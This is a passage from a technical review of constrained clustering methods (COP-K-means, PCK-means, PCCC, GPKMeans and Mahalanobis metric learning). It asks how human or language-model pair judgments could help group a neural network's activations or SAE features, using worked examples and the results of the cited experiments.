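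COP-K-means doesn't try to solve this problem. Piccialli, Russo Russo and Sudoso (2021) point out in *An Exact Algorithm for Semi-supervised Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering* that it never changes an earlier placement within a pass, so it can fail even when a legal grouping exists. Davidson and Ravi, in *Identifying and Generating Easy Sets of Constraints For Clustering*, give an example that reduces to four items in a chain, with cannot-links between A and B, B and C, and C and D. Two clusters are enough, with A and C in one and B and D in the other. But if the algorithm first places A and D together and then puts B in the other cluster, C can't go in either.

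Wagstaff restarted the algorithm from different random centres when this happened, which was enough in her experiments. Davidson and Ravi instead changed the order in which items were placed. They set aside the item with the fewest cannot-links, repeated this with the remaining items, and then placed all the items in reverse order, so that the most constrained ones tended to go first. On six standard data sets, this allowed nearly ten times as many random cannot-links before the algorithm consistently failed. Other researchers have used integer programming to place all the items at once. Piccialli and colleagues can find a grouping that is guaranteed to be the best legal one, but only for up to about 800 items, whereas the BERT study had 210,000 word occurrences.

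In Wagstaff's experiments, COP-K-means failed most often with an intermediate number of judgments. Davidson and Ravi explain that a few judgments leave plenty of freedom in assigning items to clusters, while a great many merge the items into about as many must-linked groups as there are clusters, so each group can have its own cluster. An intermediate number leaves many partial groups with cannot-links between them.

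Failure is probably a smaller risk for activations than these results suggest, because researchers usually ask for many clusters. COP-K-means fails to place an item only if every cluster contains one of the item's cannot-link partners. With the 64 clusters that ADAG used for its capitals questions, the item would need cannot-links to at least 64 different items or must-linked groups. The risk is greater if the researcher asks for fewer clusters than the judge has concepts in mind, which is easy to do when nobody knows how many concepts the network represents. *Intractability and Clustering with Constraints* (Davidson and Ravi, 2007) proves that even estimating the smallest workable number of clusters from the judgments is intractable in general. Finding the fewest judgments to drop so that the rest can be satisfied is also intractable.

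### Judgments generated from labels

Wagstaff and colleagues tested COP-K-means on six small data sets for which they knew the correct groups. To generate a judgment, they picked two items at random and looked up their labels. The pair became a must-link if the labels matched and a cannot-link if they didn't, so every judgment was correct. They gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters and scored the results with the Rand index.

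They reported an overall score, which covers all the items, and a held-out score. For the held-out score, they drew judgments from only nine-tenths of the items, clustered all of them, and scored the remaining tenth, which no judgment involved directly or through the closure. They held out each tenth in turn and averaged 100 repetitions. The table shows the four data sets for which they gave complete figures. Its "settled in advance" column gives the share of all pairs that the judgments and their closure decide before any clustering.

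| Data set | Items / groups | Random judgments | Plain k-means | Settled in advance | Overall | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 47 / 4 | 100 | 87% | 48% | 99% | 98% |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 50 / 2 | 100 | 69% | 73% | 96% | 82% |
| Parts of speech | 50 / 3 | 100 | 58% | 56% | 87% | 70% |
| Tic-tac-toe boards | 100 / 2 | 500 | 51% | 80% | 92% | 56% |

The overall score is inflated because it includes pairs whose answers the algorithm was given. The 500 tic-tac-toe judgments determine the answers for 80% of all pairs, and COP-K-means gets those right automatically because it may not break a judgment. To reach 92% overall, it needs to get only 60% of the remaining pairs right (12 of the other 20 percentage points). Guessing between two equal groups would get about 50%. For the soybeans, the same calculation gives 98% (51 of the remaining 52 points). Both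 figures are close to the held-out scores.

The held-out score is the one that matters for grouping activations, because nearly all the benefit must come from items that nobody has judged.

COP-K-means can help those items only by moving the centres. In the five-feature example, plain k-means puts the centres at 0.5 and 5.67, so a sixth feature at 3.5 would be nearer to the right-hand one. After the must-link, with the items taken from left to right, the centres are at 1.67 and 6.5, and the left-hand one is nearer. Moving the centres works if items of the same group are already fairly close together in the space. Tic-tac-toe boards grouped by winner are not, because the winner depends on how the marks line up, and two boards that agree on most squares can have different winners. Judgments about activations could fail in the same way if the judge's concept has little influence on the distances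 between the activations.

When Wagstaff repeated the experiments for her thesis, the held-out score fell slightly to 96% for the soybeans but rose for the other data sets, reaching 61% for tic-tac-toe. By then she was merging must-linked items and using a cannot-linked pair as two of the starting centres, which may explain some of the improvement. On a data set of wines, the held-out score rose from 71% without judgments to 80% with 500.

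These are large numbers of judgments for such small data sets. The soybean experiment used about two judgments per item, and at that rate the BERT study would need about 450,000. Wagstaff points out that labelling 15 items produces more than 100 pair judgments, so anyone who knows the labels would do better to supply the labels directly.

The averages also don't show how much the result depends on which pairs are judged. Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson, in *When is Constrained Clustering Beneficial, and Why?*, ran COP-K-means from the same starting centres with 100 random sets of 50 correct judgments. On a data set of iris flowers, the Rand index ranged from 82.2% to 93.4%. On three other data sets, it differed by 4 to 7 points between the best and worst sets of judgments. Basu and Davidson (2006), in *Clustering with Constraints*, warn that some sets of correct judgments make the result worse,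 which is a reason to choose pairs with care instead of at random.

Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson also found that accuracy was lower when plain k-means would have broken more of the judgments. The correlation was −0.95 for COP-K-means and −0.60 for an algorithm that allows broken judgments but penalizes them. These correlations pool four data sets, and k-means would both score lower and break more judgments on a difficult data set, whether or not the judgments helped. The correlations therefore don't show that judgments are unhelpful where k-means gets the grouping wrong, which is where a researcher mainly needs them.

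### Finding traffic lanes

The most impressive result in the 2001 paper comes from working out which lane of a freeway each car was in. Wagstaff and colleagues used satellite positioning records from the cars, describing each point by its distance along the road and its sideways offset from a centre line. Across 20 stretches of road, with between 115 and 1,160 points each, plain k-means averaged 58.0% on the Rand index. The judgments alone settled 50.4% of the pairs. COP-K-means, which combined the two, averaged 98.6% and was perfect on 17 of the 20 stretches.

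In this experiment, a program produced the judgments from two rules about driving, without anyone answering pair questions. The first rule put must-links between all the points from one car's trip along a stretch, unless the car changed lanes. The second put cannot-links between points at least four metres apart sideways. Across the 20 stretches, the rules produced almost 2 million judgments for about 10,700 points. Because must-links joined the points in every trip, there were hardly any points without judgments to test on, and Wagstaff and colleagues reported only overall scores. The experiment shows how well COP-K-means works when judgments cover nearly every point, which is very different from having a few hundred human answers about thousands of features.

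Wagstaff and colleagues also changed what counts as the centre of a cluster. A lane is hundreds of metres long and only a few metres wide, so a point at the far end is a long way from the lane's mean. They replaced each centre with a line segment running along the road and measured each point's distance from it. Plain k-means with the same line-shaped centres still produced compact clusters that cut across several lanes, so the new centres alone don't explain the improvement. But these centres build in knowledge of a lane's shape, and researchers rarely know in advance what shape a concept has in a network's activations. Wagstaff and colleagues report no results for COP-K-means without the line-shaped centres.

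An older method that used no judgments did slightly better, averaging 99.4%. It grouped the points by sideways offset alone, ignoring distance along the road. Once someone knew which measurement separated the lanes, the judgments were unnecessary. Similarly, ADAG's grouping of neurons depended mostly on its purpose-built similarity measure. Wagstaff and colleagues expected the older method to struggle where lanes merge or split, but all their data came from roads with a constant number of lanes.

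The driving rules were also unusually reliable. When Wagstaff checked them against the lanes that the drivers had reported, 99.99% of the judgments were correct. The few wrong ones all came from one stretch of road, where COP-K-means still scored 99.8%. When she loosened the rule for spotting lane changes, the share of correct judgments there fell slightly, to 99.86%, and the score barely changed. Because the judgments were still so accurate, the test provides little evidence of how COP-K-means would perform with a less reliable judge. For knowledge that is only approximately right, she recommends soft constraints, which an algorithm may violate for a stated penalty.

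## Judgments as preferences with a price: PCK-means

PCK-means, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 2004, can violate a judgment, but each violation adds a penalty. It looks for the grouping with the lowest total of penalties and squared distances from items to their cluster centers. If a must-link wrongly joins two distant items, separating them may give a lower total than keeping them together. The algorithm also returns a grouping when judgments contradict one another.

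As with COP-K-means, the evidence is about the clustering step. Most of the items tested are texts, and the judgments come from known labels or a language model. None of the tests used human judges or a network's internals.

### What the penalty means

Let $l_i$ be the cluster of item $i$, $M$ the set of must-linked pairs and $C$ the set of cannot-linked pairs. PCK-means minimises

$$\sum_i \|x_i-\mu_{l_i}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{(i,j)\in M} w_{ij}\,[\,l_i\neq l_j\,] \;+\; \sum_{(i,j)\in C} \bar w_{ij}\,[\,l_i=l_j\,]$$

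The first term is the k-means total. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the second term adds $w_{ij}$ for each must-linked pair in different clusters, and the third adds $\bar w_{ij}$ for each cannot-linked pair in the same cluster. Basu and colleagues use a single penalty $w$ for every judgment in their experiments. They also put a factor of ½ in front of the distances, which halves the thresholds for $w$ below.

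In the COP-K-means example, with features at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7, the k-means grouping breaks the must-link between 1 and 4, so its total is 5.17 + $w$. The best grouping that obeys the must-link, {0, 1, 4} and {6, 7}, has a total of 9.17. Its squared distance is 4.0 higher, so it becomes the best grouping overall once $w$ exceeds 4.0. $w$ is therefore the most extra squared distance that the researcher will accept to satisfy one judgment.

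The value of $w$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. If every activation were ten times as large, the threshold would be 400 instead of 4.0. A penalty that works at one layer could have almost no effect at a layer with larger activations.

The objective also corresponds to a probabilistic model called a hidden Markov random field. In this model, the cluster labels are hidden variables, groupings that break fewer judgments have higher prior probability, and each item is a noisy observation of its cluster's centre. Minimising the objective is then the same as finding the most probable grouping given the items and the judgments.

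### Starting centres and greedy assignment

PCK-means first computes the transitive closure, as COP-K-means does. Each set of items joined by must-links forms a neighbourhood. If there are at least as many neighbourhoods as clusters, the means of the largest ones become the starting centres. If there are fewer, the algorithm uses the means of all of them, then searches for an item with cannot-links to every neighbourhood to serve as the next centre. It places any remaining centres at small random offsets from the mean of the whole data set.

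PCK-means then alternates between two steps. In the first, it goes through the items in random order and puts each one in the cluster with the lowest sum of squared distance and penalties, given the current clusters of the item's partners. In the second, it moves each centre to the mean of its cluster.

Neither step can raise the total. An item changes cluster only if its distance and penalties add up to less in the new one. As in k-means, moving the centres can't raise the sum of squared distances, and it doesn't change the penalties, because they depend only on which items share a cluster. There are finitely many groupings, so the algorithm eventually converges. Basu and colleagues describe the result as a local minimum.

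Despite this guarantee, PCK-means can stop at a grouping that moving one feature would improve. Suppose it starts from the k-means grouping of the five features, with centres at 0.5 and 5.67. The feature at 4 has a squared distance of 12.25 to the left-hand centre and 2.78 to the right-hand one. Moving it left therefore appears to add 9.47 to the sum of squared distances, and the algorithm moves it only if $w$ exceeds 9.47. The true increase is only 4.0, because both centres would shift after the move and reduce the distances. The assignment step doesn't account for this reduction because it holds the centres still. With $w = 9$, PCK-means stops at a total of 14.17, although moving the feature would bring the total down to 9.17.

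A very large penalty $w$ isn't a safe remedy. Moving the feature at 1 to the right-hand cluster would add 21.53 in squared distance. If $w$ exceeds this increase and the algorithm considers this feature before its partner, it moves the feature right to satisfy the must-link. The result is {0} and {1, 4, 6, 7}, the same poor grouping in which COP-K-means can get stuck.

| Penalty $w$ | Best grouping | Greedy result, starting from k-means |
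|---|---|---|
| Below 4.0 | {0, 1}, {4, 6, 7} | {0, 1}, {4, 6, 7} |
| 4.0 to 9.47 | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} | {0, 1}, {4, 6, 7} |
| 9.47 to 21.53 | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} |
| Above 21.53 | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} | {0, 1, 4}, {6, 7} or {0}, {1, 4, 6, 7}, depending on the order |

Choosing the starting centres from the must-links can help. In the example, the features at 1 and 4 form a neighbourhood with its mean at 2.5, and the other centre starts near the overall mean of 3.6. With $w = 5$ and the features taken from left to right, those at 0 and 1 are assigned to the first cluster. The feature at 4 is slightly closer to the second centre, but the penalty for separating it from the feature at 1 outweighs the difference, so it is assigned to the first cluster too. PCK-means then reaches the best grouping, which it could not do from the k-means centres with this penalty. But if it takes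 the feature at 4 first, it returns to the k-means grouping.

### Starting centres mattered more than penalties

Basu and colleagues compared three values of $w$ on 300 messages from three online discussion groups about similar computing topics. With $w = 0$, the judgments only determined the starting centres. With a very high $w$, they acted as hard constraints. The third value was in between. All the judgments came from the true labels, and the scores covered only a held-out tenth of the messages.

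The three settings gave similar scores, and Basu and colleagues concluded that good starting centres help much more than enforcing the judgments during clustering. This makes sense because the judgments affect held-out items only through the centres. PCK-means leaves the distances unchanged, but its successor, MPCK-means, also adjusts them to fit the judgments.

Must-links make good starting centres only if they cover the different concepts, and random pairs rarely do. With few random judgments, several of the largest neighbourhoods can come from the same true group, and the scores in these experiments fluctuated until the number of judgments grew. The problem would be worse with many concepts. With 64 concepts of equal size, about one random pair in 64 would be a must-link, so 1,000 judgments would produce about 16. Most of the 64 centres would then start without any must-links to guide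 them.

Every answer in this experiment was correct, so the similar scores also don't show whether $w$ matters when some answers are wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest choosing $w$ by how much the researcher trusts the judgments, or setting it to roughly the average distance or similarity between pairs of items. They used 0.001 for documents and 1 for measurements of iris flowers.

Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, ran PCK-means on 20,000 pair judgments from a language model. They tuned the penalty $w$ separately for each data set, using examples with known labels. Compared with plain k-means, matched accuracy rose from 57.5% to 65.3% on tweets and from 77.7% to 79.6% on requests to a digital assistant, but fell from 64.0% to 59.6% on customers' questions to a bank. So the judgments can lower accuracy even when the penalty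 is tuned. Tuning $w$ this way would also be difficult for activations, since a researcher with labelled examples of the concepts would have less need for pair judgments.

### Different prices for different judgments

A judge may be sure that "Houston" belongs with "Dallas" but unsure about "Texas Instruments". A single $w$ gives both answers the same weight. *An algorithm for clustering with confidence-based must-link and cannot-link constraints* (Baumann and Hochbaum, 2022) describes PCCC, which weights each soft judgment by a confidence value between 0 and 1, multiplied by a common penalty $P$. PCCC also accepts hard constraints, so the researcher can enforce a few certain answers and treat the rest as preferences.

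In their test of noisy judgments, Baumann and Hochbaum set $P$ to the average distance over all pairs of an item and a cluster centre. For the five features and the k-means centres, the average squared distance is 14.4. A must-link between 1 and 4 with a confidence of 0.7 would then carry a penalty of about 10.1, enough to move the feature at 4. With a confidence of 0.6, the penalty would be 8.6, which is too small to move it. Basing $P$ on the data also removes the problem of scale.

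PCCC uses integer programming to assign all the items together instead of one at a time, so the result doesn't depend on their order. It would never put the features at 1 and 4 in the right-hand cluster, because putting both in the left-hand one gives a lower objective value. But PCCC still holds the centres fixed while it assigns the items, so the penalty in this example still has to exceed 9.47, not 4.0.

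Solving the integer program takes longer than a greedy pass, so PCCC can consider only the few nearest clusters for each item. With this shortcut, it handled data sets of up to 70,000 items.

To test the confidence values, Baumann and Hochbaum generated 72 sets of partly wrong judgments for three small data sets. They compared three versions of PCCC, which treated the judgments as hard, as soft with equal weights, or as soft with confidence weights. With medium-sized sets of judgments, the two soft versions did about equally well, while the hard version scored well below plain k-means. With larger sets, the version with confidence weights did best, by the widest margin when many judgments were wrong.

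The program that generated the judgments also gave each one a confidence value to indicate how reliable it was. A person who feels 90% sure may be right much less often than that, and the test doesn't show how much the benefit would shrink if the confidence values were misleading.

Others have tried to weight judgments without asking the judge for a confidence value. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Cost-Effective Text Clustering with Large Language Models*, compute each pair's weight from the positions of its two texts. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints*, ask a language model the same question five or ten times. They find a distance within which its answers are consistent, then treat must-links between texts closer than that as hard and other must-links as soft. Repeating a question can reveal guesses but not mistakes that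 the model makes every time.

### Limiting the damage from one wrong must-link

PCK-means treats judgments as soft during clustering, but it first computes their transitive closure as if they were all correct, and confidence weights don't fix this. One wrong must-link between a group of 20 Texas features and a group of 20 Georgia features still turns into 400 must-links, and keeping the two states apart adds a penalty of $400w$. Basu and colleagues note that their model assumes consistent judgments, and they suggest leaving out some of the inferred judgments if the answers are noisy.

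GPKMeans, which Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, puts a ceiling on the penalty instead. It treats all the items joined by must-links as one group and gives the whole group a single penalty. If a group has $m$ items, of which $n_k$ are in cluster $k$, the penalty is $\lambda_{\mathrm{ML}}$ times

$$\frac{m-\max_k n_k}{m-1}$$

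The numerator counts the items outside the cluster that holds most of the group. The fraction is 0 if all the items are in the same cluster and 1 if every item is in a different cluster. For the 40 features joined by mistake, separating Texas from Georgia gives 20/39, so the penalty is about half of $\lambda_{\mathrm{ML}}$.

Cannot-links come in sets of items that should all be in different clusters. The penalty for a set is $\lambda_{\mathrm{CL}}$ times the share of its pairs that ended up together:

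$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

For a group of two, both formulas reduce to the ordinary pair penalties of PCK-means.

The ceiling also weakens correct judgments. Suppose 39 members of a correct must-link group are in one cluster and the last member is in another. Moving it to join them lowers the penalty by $\lambda_{\mathrm{ML}}/39$, whereas in PCK-means with the full closure it would lower the penalty by $39w$. In a large group, GPKMeans can therefore correct a stray item only if the item was already close to switching clusters.

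GPKMeans also fixes the reluctance of the greedy step. Before moving an item $x$ from a cluster of $a$ items with mean $\mu_a$ to a cluster of $b$ items with mean $\mu_b$, it calculates how much the squared error will change once both centres have shifted:

$$\frac{b}{b+1}\|x-\mu_b\|^2-\frac{a}{a-1}\|x-\mu_a\|^2$$

For the feature at 4, this is ⅔ × 12.25 − 1½ × 2.78, or 4.0, so GPKMeans would move the feature as soon as the penalty exceeded 4.0. It makes a move only if the total falls, so it must eventually stop, at a point where moving any single item can't lower the total. A very high penalty can still lead to a poor grouping if GPKMeans checks the feature at 1 first.

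Nie and colleagues also prove that, for any grouping, wrongly judged groups can change the objective by no more than the sum of their $\lambda$ values, however many pairs each group implies. The proof does not limit how many items end up in the wrong cluster, so a test on real data is still necessary.

### Testing the solvers on noisy judgments

Nie and colleagues tested GPKMeans on nine text data sets, each with 2,974 to 5,940 texts and 10 to 150 true groups. Most contain requests to digital assistants or a bank, grouped by what the user wants or by subject area. The others contain comments grouped by emotion and Reddit posts grouped by topic. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash supplied the judgments.

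To find must-links, Nie and colleagues ran k-means and chose a few texts near the centre of each cluster. They paired each text with up to 12 of its nearest neighbours and recorded a must-link whenever the model answered that the two clearly matched. To find cannot-links, they used the procedure of Jia and colleagues, which builds sets of texts that are far apart and that the model labelled unrelated. According to the true labels, 88.9% of the 9,403 must-links and 97.8% of the 35,252 cannot-links were correct, so about 1,040 must-links and 790 cannot-links were false.

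GPKMeans, PCCC and COP-K-means received these judgments. Nie and colleagues also ran two versions of the algorithm by Jia and colleagues with that algorithm's own judgments, one that sorts must-links into hard and soft ones (LSCK-HC) and one that doesn't (LSCK). COP-K-means produced no result for the Reddit posts and failed to finish some runs on two other data sets, so the table also gives averages without Reddit.

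| Method | Judgments | Matched accuracy, nine data sets | Without Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | None | 53.08% | 54.46% |
| COP-K-means | Shared set | – | 52.95% |
| PCCC | Shared set | 53.03% | 54.53% |
| GPKMeans | Shared set | 58.75% | 60.14% |
| LSCK | Its own | 57.18% | 58.82% |
| LSCK-HC | Its own | 53.33% | 54.60% |

GPKMeans beat COP-K-means by 7.19 points on the eight data sets. About 96% of the judgments were correct, yet COP-K-means, which enforces them, scored 1.5 points below plain k-means, which ignores them. This is the clearest evidence that constraints should be soft even when the judge is fairly reliable. GPKMeans was also faster than PCCC, averaging 3.4 seconds per run compared with 128 seconds.

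Soft constraints alone don't explain the result, because PCCC can also use penalties and did no better than plain k-means. PCCC and GPKMeans differ in how large their penalties are, whether the penalties are capped, and how they search for a grouping. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

When Nie and colleagues checked every method's output against the same set of judgments, both LSCK versions violated fewer of them than GPKMeans but produced less accurate clusters. Raising the penalties in GPKMeans beyond a moderate level lowered its scores. After the team used the true labels to remove the wrong judgments, higher penalties worked better. A researcher therefore can't choose a good penalty by counting how many judgments the clustering satisfies, and needs an independent estimate of how often the judge is right.

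That estimate depends on which pairs the judge is asked about. In an extension, Nie and colleagues asked the model about 2,560 pairs per data set while the clustering was running, concentrating on texts whose cluster looked doubtful. Depending on the version, 42% to 58% of the must-links were correct, compared with 88.9% for neighbours of typical texts. A penalty suited to the easy pairs could be much too high for the difficult ones.

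Despite these errors, accuracy in the extension stayed between 58.4% and 58.9%, about the same as before. The ceiling on the penalties may have limited the effect of the errors. The judgments may also have contributed less to the original improvement than it appears from the table. Even when Nie and colleagues took the extension's answers from the true labels, accuracy reached only 59.4% to 59.8%.

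Part of the gain over plain k-means could come from the better search. GPKMeans starts from a k-means result and looks for exact improvements, which could produce tighter clusters even without any judgments. Its final squared error, relative to the starting value, was usually among the lowest of the methods compared. Nie and colleagues don't report a run with the penalties set to zero, which would separate the effect of the search from that of the judgments.

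The scores also cover all the texts, with no separate figures for held-out ones. The improvement varied widely. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.6% for grouping requests to one digital assistant by subject area, but only from 13.7% to 15.5% for grouping texts by emotion. The starting score for emotions suggests that the distances between those texts barely reflect emotion, in which case judgments about a small share of the pairs can't improve the grouping much.

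All the points in these tests are text embeddings, lists of numbers from a network designed to place texts with similar meanings close together, rather than activations from a model that someone is trying to understand. Activations in the middle of a language model also reflect grammar, spelling and the next word, so the distances between them may match a judge's concepts less well. There would then be more errors to correct, but a judgment about one pair would also be less likely to help with other items.

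### How many correct answers it takes

Nie and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of judgments when all are correct. They took 385 questions from bank customers, five for each of 77 purposes. They used the true labels to judge each of the 73,920 pairs of questions, then gave GPKMeans increasing shares of these judgments, chosen at random.

| Share of pairs judged | Number of answers | Matched accuracy |
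|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain k-means) | 0 | 62.65% |
| 10% | 7,392 | 67.17% |
| 60% | 44,352 | 87.27% |
| 70% | 51,744 | 94.65% |
| 80% | 59,136 | 100% |

The first 7,392 answers raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, and some of that could again come from the better search. The gain is small partly because almost all the answers are cannot-links. Only 770 of the 73,920 pairs belong together, so a random tenth of the pairs contains about 77 must-links. A must-link identifies a right partner for a group, while a cannot-link only rules out one of 76 wrong ones.

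The perfect score at 80% shows little about the clustering, because the judgments at that level include on average eight of the ten must-links within each group of five, which is usually enough to connect the whole group by transitive closure. A person who could name the purpose of each question could determine whether each of the 73,920 pairs belongs together with only 385 labels, about a twentieth of the number of judgments in the smallest set tested.

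## Learning a new distance from the judgments

Three hundred pair judgments cover at most 600 items, so they would leave more than 96% of the roughly 16,000 features that Li and colleagues grouped in Gemma 2 2B without a judgment. In COP-K-means and PCK-means, the judgments can affect those remaining features only by moving the cluster centres. Another approach uses the judgments to change how the algorithm measures the distance between items. If a judge keeps grouping items that differ in grammar, the algorithm can give grammar less weight for all items, including those the judge never saw.

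Again, each study covers only part of the method. The studies of clustering algorithms derived their same-or-different judgments from known labels and didn't cluster a network's internals. The studies that reorganised a network's internals used human data other than same-or-different judgments.

### Stretching and shrinking directions

Most methods learn a Mahalanobis distance, which has the form

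$$d_A(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top A\,(x-y)}$$

Here $A$ is a symmetric matrix that never makes a squared distance negative. If $A$ is the identity matrix, $d_A$ is the ordinary distance. $A$ can always be written as $L^\top L$, so $d_A$ is the ordinary distance after a linear map $L$ (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013, *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*). Learning $A$ therefore means stretching the space in some directions and shrinking it in others. K-means can then run as usual.

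Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, introduced the approach for users who would otherwise have to adjust the distance by hand whenever k-means found the wrong groups. With $M$ for the must-linked pairs and $C$ for the cannot-linked pairs, their method solves

$$\min_A \sum_{(i,j)\in M} d_A(x_i,x_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(i,j)\in C} d_A(x_i,x_j)\ \ge\ 1$$

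It brings must-linked items together while keeping cannot-linked items apart. Without the condition on the right, the best solution would shrink every distance to zero. The condition uses plain distances rather than squared ones. *Distance metric learning vs Fisher discriminant analysis* (2008) points out that squared distances would always produce a rank-one matrix, which puts all the items on a single line. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

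In the stretched version of the four-word example, Paris and Parisian differ by 2 along the grammatical side, and Paris and Rome by 1 along the city side. If the judge gives a must-link between Paris and Parisian and a cannot-link between Paris and Rome, the best $A$ gives grammar a weight of 0 and city a weight of 1. Rome and Roman then have the same position, although nobody compared them, and k-means groups the words by city. Without a learned distance, the researcher needed a second must-link to get this result.

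The example works because Rome differs from Roman in exactly the same direction as Paris differs from Parisian. In real activations, the two differences would also reflect word length, frequency and other properties, so the must-link would help with Rome and Roman only to the extent that the differences share a direction.

### Too many numbers for a few hundred answers

The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. A symmetric 2,304 × 2,304 matrix has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 = 2,655,360 independent entries, so a few hundred judgments can't determine it.

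A learned distance can agree with every judgment even if the judge answered at random. Three hundred must-links give 300 differences between activations, which span at most 300 of the 2,304 dimensions. A matrix that maps those dimensions to zero reduces every must-linked distance to zero. Cannot-linked items will almost certainly still differ in the remaining 2,004 or more dimensions, so scaling up the matrix satisfies the condition on cannot-links. Perfect agreement with the judgments is therefore no evidence that the distance will group other items correctly.

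Computation is another obstacle. Bellet and colleagues note that the original algorithm decomposes the whole matrix at every step, which is usually impractical even for data of moderate dimension.

Researchers can restrict the matrix in several ways. A diagonal matrix has one weight for each dimension and can't mix dimensions. A low-rank matrix maps the items into a space with a few dimensions, so the researcher only has to learn the map. The table gives the number of values to learn in each case for the activations of Gemma 2 2B and for an SAE with 65,536 features.

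| Form of distance | 2,304 activation dimensions | 65,536 SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 2,655,360 | about 2.1 billion |
| Map to 10 dimensions | 23,040 | 655,360 |
| Diagonal matrix | 2,304 | 65,536 |
| Diagonal matrix over 500 chosen features | – | 500 |

Even the diagonal matrix over activations has several times more weights than a typical researcher would have judgments to fit them with. It also suits activations poorly, because a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a concept. A diagonal matrix over SAE features is more suitable, since each weight then sets how much one interpretable feature counts toward the distance.

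A low-rank distance relies on the judge using only a few criteria, and some evidence suggests that this can be realistic. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam et al., 2026) presents a method that explains a table of similarities with a small number of dimensions, such as whether an object is alive or round. In simulations, it predicted missing similarities better than standard ways of filling them in, even with fewer observed similarities than values to estimate. On a network of word associations in which people had connected only 1.27% of the pairs, it separated real associations from absent ones well (an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it learns a separate position for each item instead of a map from activations, so it cannot place an item that nobody has compared with anything.

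The third option is to allow a full matrix but penalise it for moving away from the ordinary distance. Information-Theoretic Metric Learning, one of the methods that Bellet and colleagues review, uses the penalty

$$\mathrm{tr}(A)-\log\det(A)-d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a diagonal matrix, this equals the sum of $a-\log a-1$ over the weights $a$. Each term is 0 when the weight is 1 and grows without limit as the weight approaches 0, so the method can't flatten a dimension completely to satisfy a must-link. The distance also stays the same in any direction in which none of the judged pairs differ. A variant called Sparse Distance Metric Learning adds a penalty on the entries off the diagonal. Its developers designed it for data with many more dimensions than examples, and Bellet and colleagues report that it performs very well there.

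### Clustering and learning the distance together

Xing and colleagues learned the distance first and clustered afterwards, so only the judged items influenced the distance. Bilenko, Basu and Mooney (2004), in *Integrating Constraints and Metric Learning in Semi-Supervised Clustering*, combined the two steps in MPCK-means, which extends the PCK-means objective. If all clusters share one matrix, the algorithm minimises

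$$\sum_i \|x_i-\mu_{l_i}\|_A^2 - n\log\det A + \sum_{(i,j)\in M} w_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|_A^2\,[\,l_i\neq l_j\,] + \sum_{(i,j)\in C} \bar w_{ij}\left(D_A^2-\|x_i-x_j\|_A^2\right)[\,l_i=l_j\,]$$

where $\|v\|_A^2 = v^\top A v$, $n$ is the number of items and $D_A$ is the largest distance between any two items in the data set. The term with the logarithm again prevents the weights from shrinking to zero.

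The penalty for breaking a must-link is now larger when the two items are far apart, because the current distance is then badly wrong for that pair, and the penalty for breaking a cannot-link is larger when the items are close together. This makes sense if the judge is reliable, but a mistaken must-link between distant items also gets a large penalty, and it changes the distance for everything else. Jia and colleagues did the opposite with a language model's answers and treated must-links between distant texts as less trustworthy.

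MPCK-means assigns items and moves centres as PCK-means does, and then it updates the matrix. For a single diagonal matrix, the best weight for dimension $d$ is

$$a_d=\frac{n}{\displaystyle\sum_i (x_{id}-\mu_{l_i d})^2+\sum_{\text{broken } M} w_{ij}(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2+\sum_{\text{broken } C}\bar w_{ij}\left[(x'_d-x''_d)^2-(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2\right]}$$

where $x'$ and $x''$ are the two items farthest apart. A dimension loses weight if it varies a lot within the current clusters or if a broken must-link differs along it.

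Suppose the algorithm has grouped the four words into nouns and adjectives, which breaks the must-link between Paris and Parisian. The within-cluster sum is 1 for city and 0 for grammar. The broken must-link adds $4w$ to the grammar sum, so the weights are 4 for city and $1/w$ for grammar. With $w=4$, the rescaled city side has length 2 and the grammatical side has length 1, which reverses the original proportions. With these weights held fixed, the best k-means grouping is by city.

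MPCK-means doesn't hold the weights fixed, however. In the next pass, it moves either Paris or Parisian to join the other and recomputes the weights from the new clusters. It then stops with three words in one cluster and one in the other, because the weights have adapted to that grouping. If it starts with one centre midway between Paris and Parisian, as its rule for choosing starting centres recommends, it groups the words by city in the first pass. The learned distance therefore depends on the starting centres too.

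Bilenko and colleagues' algorithm can also give each cluster its own matrix, so that one cluster may be long and thin while another is round. For activations, this would worsen the problem of having too many values to learn. With 64 clusters and full matrices, there would be roughly 170 million.

### What the learned distance added

Bilenko and colleagues tested MPCK-means on six small data sets, including measurements of flowers and wines and images of handwritten digits. They generated up to 1,000 judgments from the true labels and scored held-out items by F1, computed over pairs of items in the same group. To separate the two uses of the judgments, they also ran PCK-means, which keeps the ordinary distance, and a version that learned the distance but didn't use the judgments to choose centres.

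MPCK-means did better than either, but part of the gain didn't come from the judgments. On three of the data sets, the versions with adjustable weights were already ahead without any judgments, because giving less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within clusters helped by itself. On the wine data, adding judgments made little further difference. Before crediting pair judgments with an improvement, researchers should therefore compare against a method that adjusts the weights without judgments.

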